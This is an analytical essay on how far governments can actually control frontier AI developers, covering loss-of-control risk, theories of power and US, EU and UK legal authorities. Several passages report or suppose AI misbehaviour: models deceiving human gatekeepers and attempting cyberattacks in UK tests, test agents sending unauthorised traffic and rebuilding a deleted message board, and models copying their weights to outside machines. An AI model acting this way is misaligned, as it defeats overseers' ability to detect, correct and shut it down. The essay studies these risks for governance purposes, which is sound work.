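# What governments may do and what they can do: nominal and effective leverage over frontier AI developers

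## Developers, governments and the idea of a point of no return

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single such model can write software, prove theorems and draft a letter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier developers. Few companies can afford this work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most of that goes on people, data and computing capacity, which the field calls "compute". When California's legislators drafted a law for these companies in 2025, analysts at the California State Assembly identified them by their "extraordinarily high amount of compute power".

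Governments have several reasons to take an interest in frontier AI developers. Criminals use AI to write scams and break into computers, and a novice might one day use it to build a biological weapon. These concerns would be familiar to a regulator of any risky industry. People might also lose control of the AI systems themselves and be unable to regain it, a risk with no close precedent.

### From training to release

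Bengio and colleagues divide the making of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples, many from the internet. In pre-training, they train the model on these examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular purpose. In post-training, staff adapt it to a purpose by training it on chosen examples, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising others, and testing it repeatedly until it meets their specification. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as content filters and tools for browsing the web or carrying out a plan. (GPT-5 was a model in this sense, and ChatGPT was the system around it.) Developers then deploy the system and continue to monitor and update it for a long time. In practice the stages overlap, and developers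 go back and forth between them.

A company deploys an AI system externally when it lets customers or the public use the system through a website or a programming interface. The company may also release the model's weights, the numbers tuned in training, for anyone to download. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development, when the system exists but nobody relies on it yet. An internally deployed model is already used for real work, and the company may release it later or never.

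The version of a model that employees use often differs from the one customers get. Companies run "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal system may also have permission to read the company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs, which no company would let a customer's chatbot do. Much of the work these internal systems do is AI research. By January 2026, when Kwon and Casper were writing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. OpenAI's Sam Altman had set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

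The path from training to release is therefore closer to a loop, in which staff use the current internal model to help design and train the next one. The public sees only the models that the company releases. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment because what a company does with its models internally determines which products will exist later, and when. The loop also means that a model can have large effects before anyone outside the company has used it.

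### The public bodies that deal with developers

In the United States, the developers' main contact is a testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Secretary renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Since 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new wording matches a presidential order of September 2026 directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*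 says that the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and do not include loss of control.

The stated mission of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, in a reorganisation set out in the department's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Its staff test new models with the cooperation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but Eastern Eye notes that the institute does not approve or ban models.

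The EU AI Office is the only regulator of the three. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act's obligations for developers of these models took effect in August 2025.

### What losing control would mean

The phrase "loss of control" has no settled meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer a common definition clear enough to act on, although lawmakers in California and the EU have already written the term into their rules. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act, refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). Bengio and colleagues set a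 stricter standard, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A model that ignored shutdown commands for an afternoon might meet the European definition but would not meet this stricter one, which is the one that raises the problem of acting before it is too late.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such a scenario requires three things. First, the system must be able to undermine human control, which would include deceiving people, noticing when testers are watching, carrying out long-term plans and copying itself to other machines. Second, it must have a propensity to use that ability, either because someone instructs it to or because training has left it with goals its developers did not intend. Third, people must deploy it with enough access and permissions to act on that propensity. A customer-service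 chatbot has little access, whereas a system with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself. By that standard, a developer's own offices look like one of the more exposed settings, given what companies let internal models do.

Experts disagree about how likely all this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control, partly because AI agents still lost track of long tasks. That judgement has dated quickly. By their own figures, the length of task an agent could manage alone had been doubling about every seven months, so if the trend held, it has more than doubled since.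 Eastern Eye reports that, within a few weeks, UK AISI's researchers caught models attempting cyberattacks, creating fake online identities and deceiving human gatekeepers. Testers noticed these episodes, which is some comfort, but the institute also holds that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

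The most direct reason a loss of control might be permanent is that a model is a file. If a system has copied its weights to machines that its developer does not own, switching off the original does little to stop it, and a system skilled at hacking could also obstruct the people trying to find the copies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for emergency response on whether regaining control is "extremely costly", which still leaves responders some means of acting, or "impossible". If it is impossible, the outcome would last indefinitely, whether that is extinction or a world in which people live on with little say in how it runs.

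Some routes to a point of no return also don't involve an AI system escaping. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and cases in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. In the gradual case, the difficulty would be society's dependence on many systems, much like its dependence on electricity, rather than a rogue copy that had to be found. Each system could be switched off, but no government could accept the consequences of switching them all off.

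### The day it becomes too late

Daniel Kokotajlo's short post *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) argues that people working to reduce the risk of an irreversible AI takeover should plan around the point of no return, the day after which "we AI risk reducers" can no longer do much to lower the risk. Many people in the field were choosing careers by asking when AI would take over, reasoning that a plan that pays off after that date is worthless. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied that the plan might be worthless much sooner. Most people use "takeover" to mean AI systems firmly in political control, giving humans orders and monopolising violence. The point of no return could come years before that, and years before milestones such as a doubling of world output within four years.

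In one of the post's three examples, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it "in its box", cut off from the world. Nobody knows how to align it (make its goals match what people want). Other groups will soon build their own, there isn't time to convince them of the danger, and the only way to oppose their systems would be to use another unaligned one. The AI conquest might take years, but Kokotajlo thinks it is already too late to prevent it.

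In the next scenario, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and begun to speed up growth. Their capabilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe, and so much money depends on them that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down or keep AI out of positions of power. The people who saw this coming wish they had started safety research, or a political movement, when the opposition was weaker.

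In the last example, AI is good only at persuasion, and its use has wrecked the relevant groups' ability to work out what is true. Every question has become tribal. Governments and AI projects listen to the factions with the most money and data, and there is no hope of getting them to take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the people trying to reduce the risk have fallen apart as a community or become worse at finding the truth.

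Only the first of these involves anything like the machine most people imagine. In the other two, human institutions lose the ability to respond, and an observer watching only the technology would notice nothing special on the day it happened. Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with much the same thought about existential risks in general. Ord compares them to climate change, where the effects arrive long after the choices that caused them, so the date that matters is the last one on which somebody could still have acted.

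Kokotajlo's post briefly adds that influence over the future might decline over several years rather than vanish on one day, and that the decline might have already started. If so, the date of the point of no return depends partly on where one draws the line, and it makes more sense to ask when a particular actor, with particular means, can no longer change the outcome. A cook with a damp cloth loses the ability to put out a kitchen fire long before a fire brigade does. The brigade can also arrive too late, and the farther away its station is, the earlier someone has to call.

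### The state's own point of no return

The "we" in Kokotajlo's definition is a loose group of researchers and campaigners who rely on research and persuasion. In the first example, the risk reducers fail because they cannot convince the other developers in time. A government would not have to convince the developers on its own territory, since it could order them to stop, though it could not do the same to those abroad. Its last chance to act might therefore come later than the researchers'. But the other two examples suggest that a state may lose the ability to act while keeping all its legal powers, if its politicians depend on AI revenue or its public debate has collapsed.

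Heads of government have begun to talk in similar terms. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", at which it might improve itself without human direction (Self 2026, *Burnham*). Such a change in the technology would come on the same day for everyone, but a point of no return is specific to each actor, so Britain could reach its own at a different time from America or a developer.

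A government can have nominal leverage over a frontier developer, the legal power to stop it, but lack effective leverage, the ability to make a difference with that power. It may not know which models the company is running, it may employ too few people who can judge what the company tells it, or it may learn of the danger too late for any order to take effect. In any of these cases, its last practical chance to prevent a loss of control comes before its last legal one, and it could miss that chance without noticing. Are governments in that position at the end of 2026? How much time could they regain by making developers report to them, or by placing their own testers inside the companies?

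## The difference between holding a power and being able to use it

A government's nominal leverage consists of the orders that the law, or a recognised official power, entitles it to give a developer. A lawyer can establish it by reading statutes. Its effective leverage is the difference it could make to what the developer does. Documents cannot establish this, because it depends on what the developer would have done without the government's intervention.

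### Power as a difference in probabilities

The political scientist Robert Dahl built this comparison into a definition. In Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), a man stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left at a junction where it normally goes straight on does have power. Dahl measures the amount by subtraction:

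*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the other party takes some step if the first party acts, and *p*₂ is the probability that it does so if the first party does nothing. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so *M* is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred, so *M* is 0.98. Dahl also separates the base of a power (the right to fail a student) from the means of using it (the threat). A base has no effect until somebody uses it, and a statute is a base in this sense.

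For a frontier developer, the step is whatever would avert the danger, such as halting a particular training run before a particular date. Then *p*₁ is the chance that the developer takes this step when the government is determined to prevent such dangers and has only its actual information, staff and time. Effective leverage is *p*₁ minus *p*₂. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same event, so any figure for effective leverage will be an estimate.

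An alternative to estimating what a government can do is to count its resources: laws, budgets and testers. The philosopher Peter Morriss called this the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that counting is legitimate if the count is relative, since the power of money depends on how much of it other people have. If so, the number of testers a government employs is of little use without the number of models they have to follow.

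Even a well-equipped government may be unable to act when it needs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she can't serve in her current situation. A government with good laws and skilled staff is in much the same position if it has not heard about a dangerous model.

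### Why the better-informed party tends to get its way

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a similar gap inside companies between "formal authority", the right to decide, and "real authority", effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally control the board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

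In their model, a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent proposes one of several projects, which all look alike at first. Each party can put effort into investigating the projects, and then learns either everything about them or nothing. If the principal is informed, it picks the project it prefers. Otherwise, it can base its decision only on the agent's proposal.

Suppose a developer has three possible plans for a new AI model. One is worth 100 to the government, one is worth nothing, and one is worth −200. The government cannot tell which is which. If it picks at random, it loses 33 on average, and if it blocks everything, it gets zero. The developer can tell them apart and proposes its favourite. It dislikes the harmful plan too, and there is a 60% chance that its favourite is also the government's, so approving the proposal is worth 60 to the government on average. The government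 has the right to refuse, but refusing would leave it worse off, so it approves every time, even though it knows that four proposals in ten are not what it would have chosen.

Now let the government investigate, with a 10% chance of learning the truth, against 90% for the developer. If *B* is the value of the government's favourite plan, *E* and *e* are the two parties' chances of being informed, and *α* is the chance that their favourites coincide, the government's expected gain before the cost of investigating is:

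*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

With these numbers that comes to 58.6. The government makes its own choice in 10% of cases, and the developer's proposal goes through in 81%. In 32% of all cases the government approves a plan that it would have overruled had it known more. If its chance of being informed rises to 50%, the gain rises to 77 and the share of mistaken approvals falls to 18%, without any change in the law. (In the full model the agent also works less hard as the principal investigates more, but a company has commercial reasons to understand its own products.)

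The result depends heavily on the payoffs. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that their principal prefers the wrong project to no project at all, which is a poor assumption where the wrong project could be a catastrophe. If the government loses 200 whenever the developer's preferred project differs from its own, approving is worth −20 on average, and an uninformed government should refuse everything. It could also refuse only until the developer produces evidence that rules out the harmful plan. This is a good argument for making developers prove safety in advance, but it works only with what economists call hard information, which the other side can verify at once. UK AISI's view that no reliable proof exists for more powerful systems suggests that such evidence is scarce.

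It also works only if the developer must ask permission before starting. A government may instead let companies start work freely and keep a right to stop them, an arrangement that Aghion and Tirole call "contingent delegation". Stopping a running project causes a loss, so the principal, here the government, does it only if it learns that continuing would cause a larger one. A principal without that information lets the project run.

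A new power to halt training could, on its own, reduce what a government learns. In the example, the developer gets its favourite plan 60% of the time if the government is informed and 90% of the time if it isn't, so the developer gains by keeping quiet. When the parties' aims differ enough, an agent in the model volunteers less to a principal who can overrule it than to one who can't. This might help explain why companies cooperate with a body like UK AISI, which cannot ban their models, and it is a reason to pair any new power with a duty to report.

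The model fits governments only loosely, because a principal in a company hires the agent and can choose how much authority to hand over, while a government has to deal with whichever developers exist. But the mechanism requires only that one party decides and another knows more. Time pressure makes the problem worse, since the sooner a product will be obsolete, the less time the principal spends checking and the more likely the principal is to approve.

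### Long reach and short reach

Aghion and Tirole's principal lacks information, and historical rulers also had trouble enforcing their decisions at a distance. The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who shouts "off with his head" and gets her wish if the person is nearby, though her subjects are fairly safe once out of her sight. Armies in the ancient Near East could march only about 60 to 75 miles without support, so emperors with almost unlimited powers had to rule through local notables.

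The leaders of modern democracies cannot execute opponents or seize property on a whim, but the state can tax wages at source and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day. Mann treats the two powers as independent. Medieval European kings had little of either, Rome had mainly despotic power, and the Soviet Union had a good deal of both.

Nominal leverage differs from despotic power because it can depend on institutions that a despot bypasses. For example, a law may let a minister halt a training run, subject to appeal in the courts. Infrastructural power is much closer to effective leverage, and states have more of it over some groups than others. Mann thought capitalist democracies were strong in relation to individuals but "feeble in relation to dominant groups". *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) makes a related argument that state authority no longer matches the most important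 sources of power well, because private firms decide what AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A government that relies on a developer's own test results depends on the firm it oversees for information, much as an emperor depended on letters from notables.

Mann's history also suggests that such a gap can close. Writing began in the storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states and later spread to traders and village priests. In the other direction, the Soviet state used methods of surveillance and accounting much like those that capitalist firms had pioneered. Hardly any technique of power stays permanently with either the state or private groups. Methods for testing AI models could pass from companies to governments in the same way, although writing took well over a thousand years to spread.

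### Six conditions for a power to work

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while doing so can still change the outcome. A government's control over a developer, in this sense, breaks down into six conditions.

A government must notice that something is wrong before it can use a power to respond. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem that can prevent this. A regulator may need to know how much computing power a company used and what its models can do in order to show that a law covers the company, but it may have no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

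A government must also understand what it has noticed. Even a developer's own staff can fail to do this. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents that the company was testing, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. Handing over more documents does not close the widening gap between what AI systems can do and what their overseers can follow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes this gap from secrecy, which disclosure can in principle cure.

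The government then has to decide whether to use the power, and it needs a procedure that can reach a decision in time. This is harder when several ministries each hold a veto.

To use a power, a government must be able to turn its decision into a binding order. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Almost every body there that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on its own findings. Such a body might understand a danger and still only be able to warn people about it.

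The developer must obey, which requires that it can. No company can recall model weights that somebody else has already copied.

Finally, the government must be able to check the result, since even an honest attempt to comply may fail. When OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had set up during testing, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. A developer also has less reason to obey if it knows nobody will check.

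Each condition matters only if the government has met the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. To use invented figures, a government with a 90% chance at each of the six steps has a 53% chance of completing them all. If its chance of noticing the problem is only 20%, the total falls to 12%. If parliament then passed a perfect law, raising the fourth step from 90% to 100%, the total would rise only to 13%. In practice, one event can help with several steps, as when a whistleblower both reports a problem and explains it. But a strong law does little for a government that is weak at other steps, and the government must complete every step before the outcome becomes irreversible.

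### Legal authority, political will and capture

Legal authority allows a government to issue a binding order, and it can help with other steps, for instance by giving the government a right to demand records. But it cannot provide the people needed to understand those records.

A lack of political will does not reduce effective leverage, because the definition already assumes a determined government. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years. It never used the strongest of those powers, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. If using them would have saved the bank, FINMA had effective leverage and did not use it. But Rosenbacke and colleagues add that FINMA afterwards wanted stronger tools, so its existing powers may not have been enough.

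A government's will to use its powers affects its leverage in one respect, because a threat works only if the developer believes it. A government known for backing down has to issue and enforce an order to get what another government could get with a telephone call.

Regulatory capture means that officials have come to serve the company they oversee. A captured regulator and an ignorant one may both approve everything, so their records look alike. Giving both the missing information distinguishes them, because only the ignorant regulator starts making different decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

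A company may also get its way without capturing any officials. Lukes and Haglund (2005) argue in *Power and Luck* that owners of capital constrain politicians simply by going about their normal business, because a government's electoral prospects depend on how those owners behave. An official who holds back for that reason may be well informed and honest, but lacks the will to act.

### Four invented cases

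Suppose a government may cut off the electricity to any data centre that trains a dangerous model, but has never done so. Developers consult the ministry before each large training run and change their plans when it objects. This government's effective leverage is high, like Dahl's over Jones, even though a count of its shutdown orders would show none. But the man on the street corner, who commands drivers to do what they would do anyway, is also always obeyed. To tell the two cases apart, one would look for plans that changed after an objection, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider better evidence than the number of stops. They also regard a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested as "a claim, not a fact", so an occasional drill would be worthwhile.

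In another country, officials learn that one of a developer's models has been copying itself to outside computers. They order the company to shut down model A, and it obeys within the hour, but the model copying itself was B. The government had nominal leverage and the company complied fully, but averting the danger required shutting down B, and the order made that no more likely. The order may even have made it less likely, if engineers investigating B had to stop to dismantle A. Dahl allows for negative power of this kind, giving the example of a father whose son always goes swimming when asked to mow the lawn. If the officials had guessed and happened to pick B, they would have been able to avert the danger only in the sense that a person is able to roll a six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such "simple" ability with "intentional" ability, which requires some control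 over the result. A guess between two models is right half the time, and effective leverage should reflect those odds even when the guess turns out to be right.

A government might also depend on a competitor. Suppose it cannot see inside a developer by its own means, but a rival company reports that the developer is using a dangerous model internally, and the government investigates and stops it in time. If a rival would find out and report in only three such cases out of ten, and each of the other five steps has a 90% chance of success, the government would succeed in about 18% of cases. Rivals also choose what to report. If every developer is running the same risk, none has much reason to draw attention to it, so the government has almost no leverage when the danger is most widespread. Dahl describes a corporation whose president announces policies that everyone follows, but an investigator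 discovers that each one came first from the head of sales. Similarly, part of what seems to be the government's power belongs to the rival that informs it.

In the last case, the government has no legal power over a foreign developer, but its testers are good and the company values their opinion. The testers ask for a two-week delay before each release. The developer agrees eight times in ten, but would have waited only once in ten without the request. The government's nominal leverage is zero and its effective leverage is 0.7 (0.8 minus 0.1), so effective leverage can exceed nominal leverage. Several real arrangements are somewhat similar, including CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers.

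The developer would have delayed one release in ten anyway. The political theorist Brian Barry, quoted by Lukes and Haglund, called this luck, meaning the chance of getting what you want without trying. For Barry, an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome, and a two-week delay meets very little. If the same testers asked the company to abandon a model that brought in most of its revenue, it might well refuse, and their leverage over that decision would be close to zero. In an emergency, a government would have to make that kind of request.

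## What governments are legally able to order

A government that wants a developer to abandon a valuable model will probably have to order it to do so. At the end of 2026, the strongest orders American officials can give rest on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, mainly to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. No federal statute lets an official halt a training run on the ground that the model may be dangerous. The European Union has a law specifically for these models, but its force depends largely on what a company sells in Europe.

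### Export controls and the "is informed" letter

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which bind every American frontier developer.

BIS normally controls an item by adding it to a public list. The Biden administration added the weights of advanced models through the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

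An "is informed" letter is much quicker. Officials at BIS decide that some kind of transaction carries a risk named in the regulations, such as helping a weapons programme or a foreign military-intelligence service, and write privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for that transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. The company can stop the transaction or apply for a licence, which BIS may refuse. Anyone who wilfully goes ahead without a licence risks up to 20 years in prison. The 2018 Act also exempts these decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, so a developer would have to make a harder argument, for example that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the constitution.

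Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent one to Anthropic, covering access by any foreign national to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

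The order did not fit its stated legal basis well. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality, except lawful permanent US residents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a provision of the 2018 Act on "interim controls" for emerging technologies essential to national security.

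### Is using a model from abroad an export?

When a customer in Paris asks Claude a question, they receive text but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so it isn't obvious that anything has been exported. The regulations cover sending an item out of the country. They also cover a "deemed export", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country.

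Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, or any use of the running model. The weights fit best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would instead affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

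A more inventive theory treats the models' answers as the controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to ban all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, and Anthropic disputed that they were. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter named the models and not their outputs. An answer that nobody has requested is at most potentially accessible, and BIS has held that potential access to technology is not a release.

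That position comes from a 2016 rule, and it also counts against treating use of the model as an export. BIS has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such use.

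Commerce could reply that access to a model leaks its technology, because a rival can distill the model by sending it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the chance of slow extraction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chatbot's answers a release.

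The critics seem to read the text more accurately. A company called Legion Legaltech made much the same argument in a lawsuit filed on 23 June 2026. But a letter takes effect the day it arrives, while a judge may need months to rule, so a legally doubtful order can still work in an emergency if the recipient chooses to obey it.

The government's legal authority is stronger over an unreleased model. Giving a foreign employee the weights probably counts as a release under the regulations, so BIS could bar foreign employees from a model the public doesn't know about. This would disrupt a project that relied on foreign researchers, but American citizens and permanent residents could continue to train the model and use it inside the company. After a public release, the developer has a defence, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. If the developer has published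 the weights, a letter to it cannot recover them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can then work only at other chokepoints.

### Other American powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. The Harvard Law Review essay nonetheless considers it an even weaker legal basis for controlling foreign use of a model, because the Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Act also gives the government little power over an American company that trains a model in the United States for its own use.

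The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly lets the President compel companies to act. The President can require a business to fill defence orders before any others, and can allocate materials, services and facilities to national defence. The government can also demand information needed to administer these powers. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a later president could use the statute to try again, including for models still in training. The Act is a doubtful basis for stopping a run. A president might allocate the developer's chips to somebody else, but the Act allows control of the civilian market only for scarce materials essential to defence. Most of these powers also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

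The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It can issue subpoenas and similar demands for documents and testimony, and it can require special reports from companies that it does not suspect of anything. These demands can cover an unreleased model. A company that thinks a demand is too broad can ask the FTC to withdraw it, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. To take a model off the market, the FTC needs a court injunction or an order at the end of its own proceedings. Either way it must show an unlawful practice, which would be difficult for a model that has no customers yet.

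As a customer, the government can refuse to do business with a developer. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, a step Rozenshtein calls legally dubious. Such measures can cost a developer money, but they don't oblige it to stop anything.

California and New York have passed state laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans. An earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, would have required companies to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found no such duty in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has instead asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Such an injunction would restrict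 training itself, but the state must first persuade a judge to grant it.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order on frontier models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and related work. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

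The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer may ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will use it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before those partners receive the model, so it can end well before public release. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

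Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing for developing or releasing a model. But section 5 preserves the authority agencies have under other laws, so the disclaimer did not prevent the export-control letter.

The framework has gaps as a defence against loss of control. It might not cover a model that is good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking. And because the 30-day period ends at a planned release, there is no such period for a model that the company intends to keep for its own staff.

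Several lawyers and analysts think the arrangement is less voluntary than it looks. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the test is classified, so a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Developers that take part also gain a commercial advantage by helping to choose the early users. A developer could still decline, betting that officials will not escalate, but Reddy considers this unlikely after the action against Anthropic. In Dahl's terms, the export-control law is a base of power, and the memory of that letter works as a threat.

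Executive Order 14409 gives officials influence without fixing its limits. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath 2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) described the result as de facto licensing in October, when the administration had still not published the framework and outsiders did not know which models it covered. In December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, but nothing in the order makes that deadline enforceable.

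### The European Union

The EU's AI Act binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect.

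Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

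Article 93 contains the strongest power. The Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that could be €1.2 billion. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, but the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases.

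CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The rules are much weaker before a model goes on the market, because the Act excludes research, testing and development at that stage. Its preamble also says that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its newest internal model falls outside the Act, and the Commission might answer that the model is helping to build products for sale in Europe. Even if the Commission won, a recall would apply to the European market and could not make an American company delete the weights from a data centre in Texas.

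### Britain and China

UK AISI has no statutory powers. It cannot demand access to a model, compel a company to hand over documents or delay a release.

British ministers have some general powers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 they can block the purchase of an AI company, but this controls who owns the company, not what it trains. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes much further, allowing ministers to make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities if an emergency threatening serious damage to human welfare in the UK is happening or about to happen. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. In principle, such regulations could stop a training run at a British data centre before the model is released. They would apply to Google DeepMind's staff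 in London but not to its parent company's computers in America.

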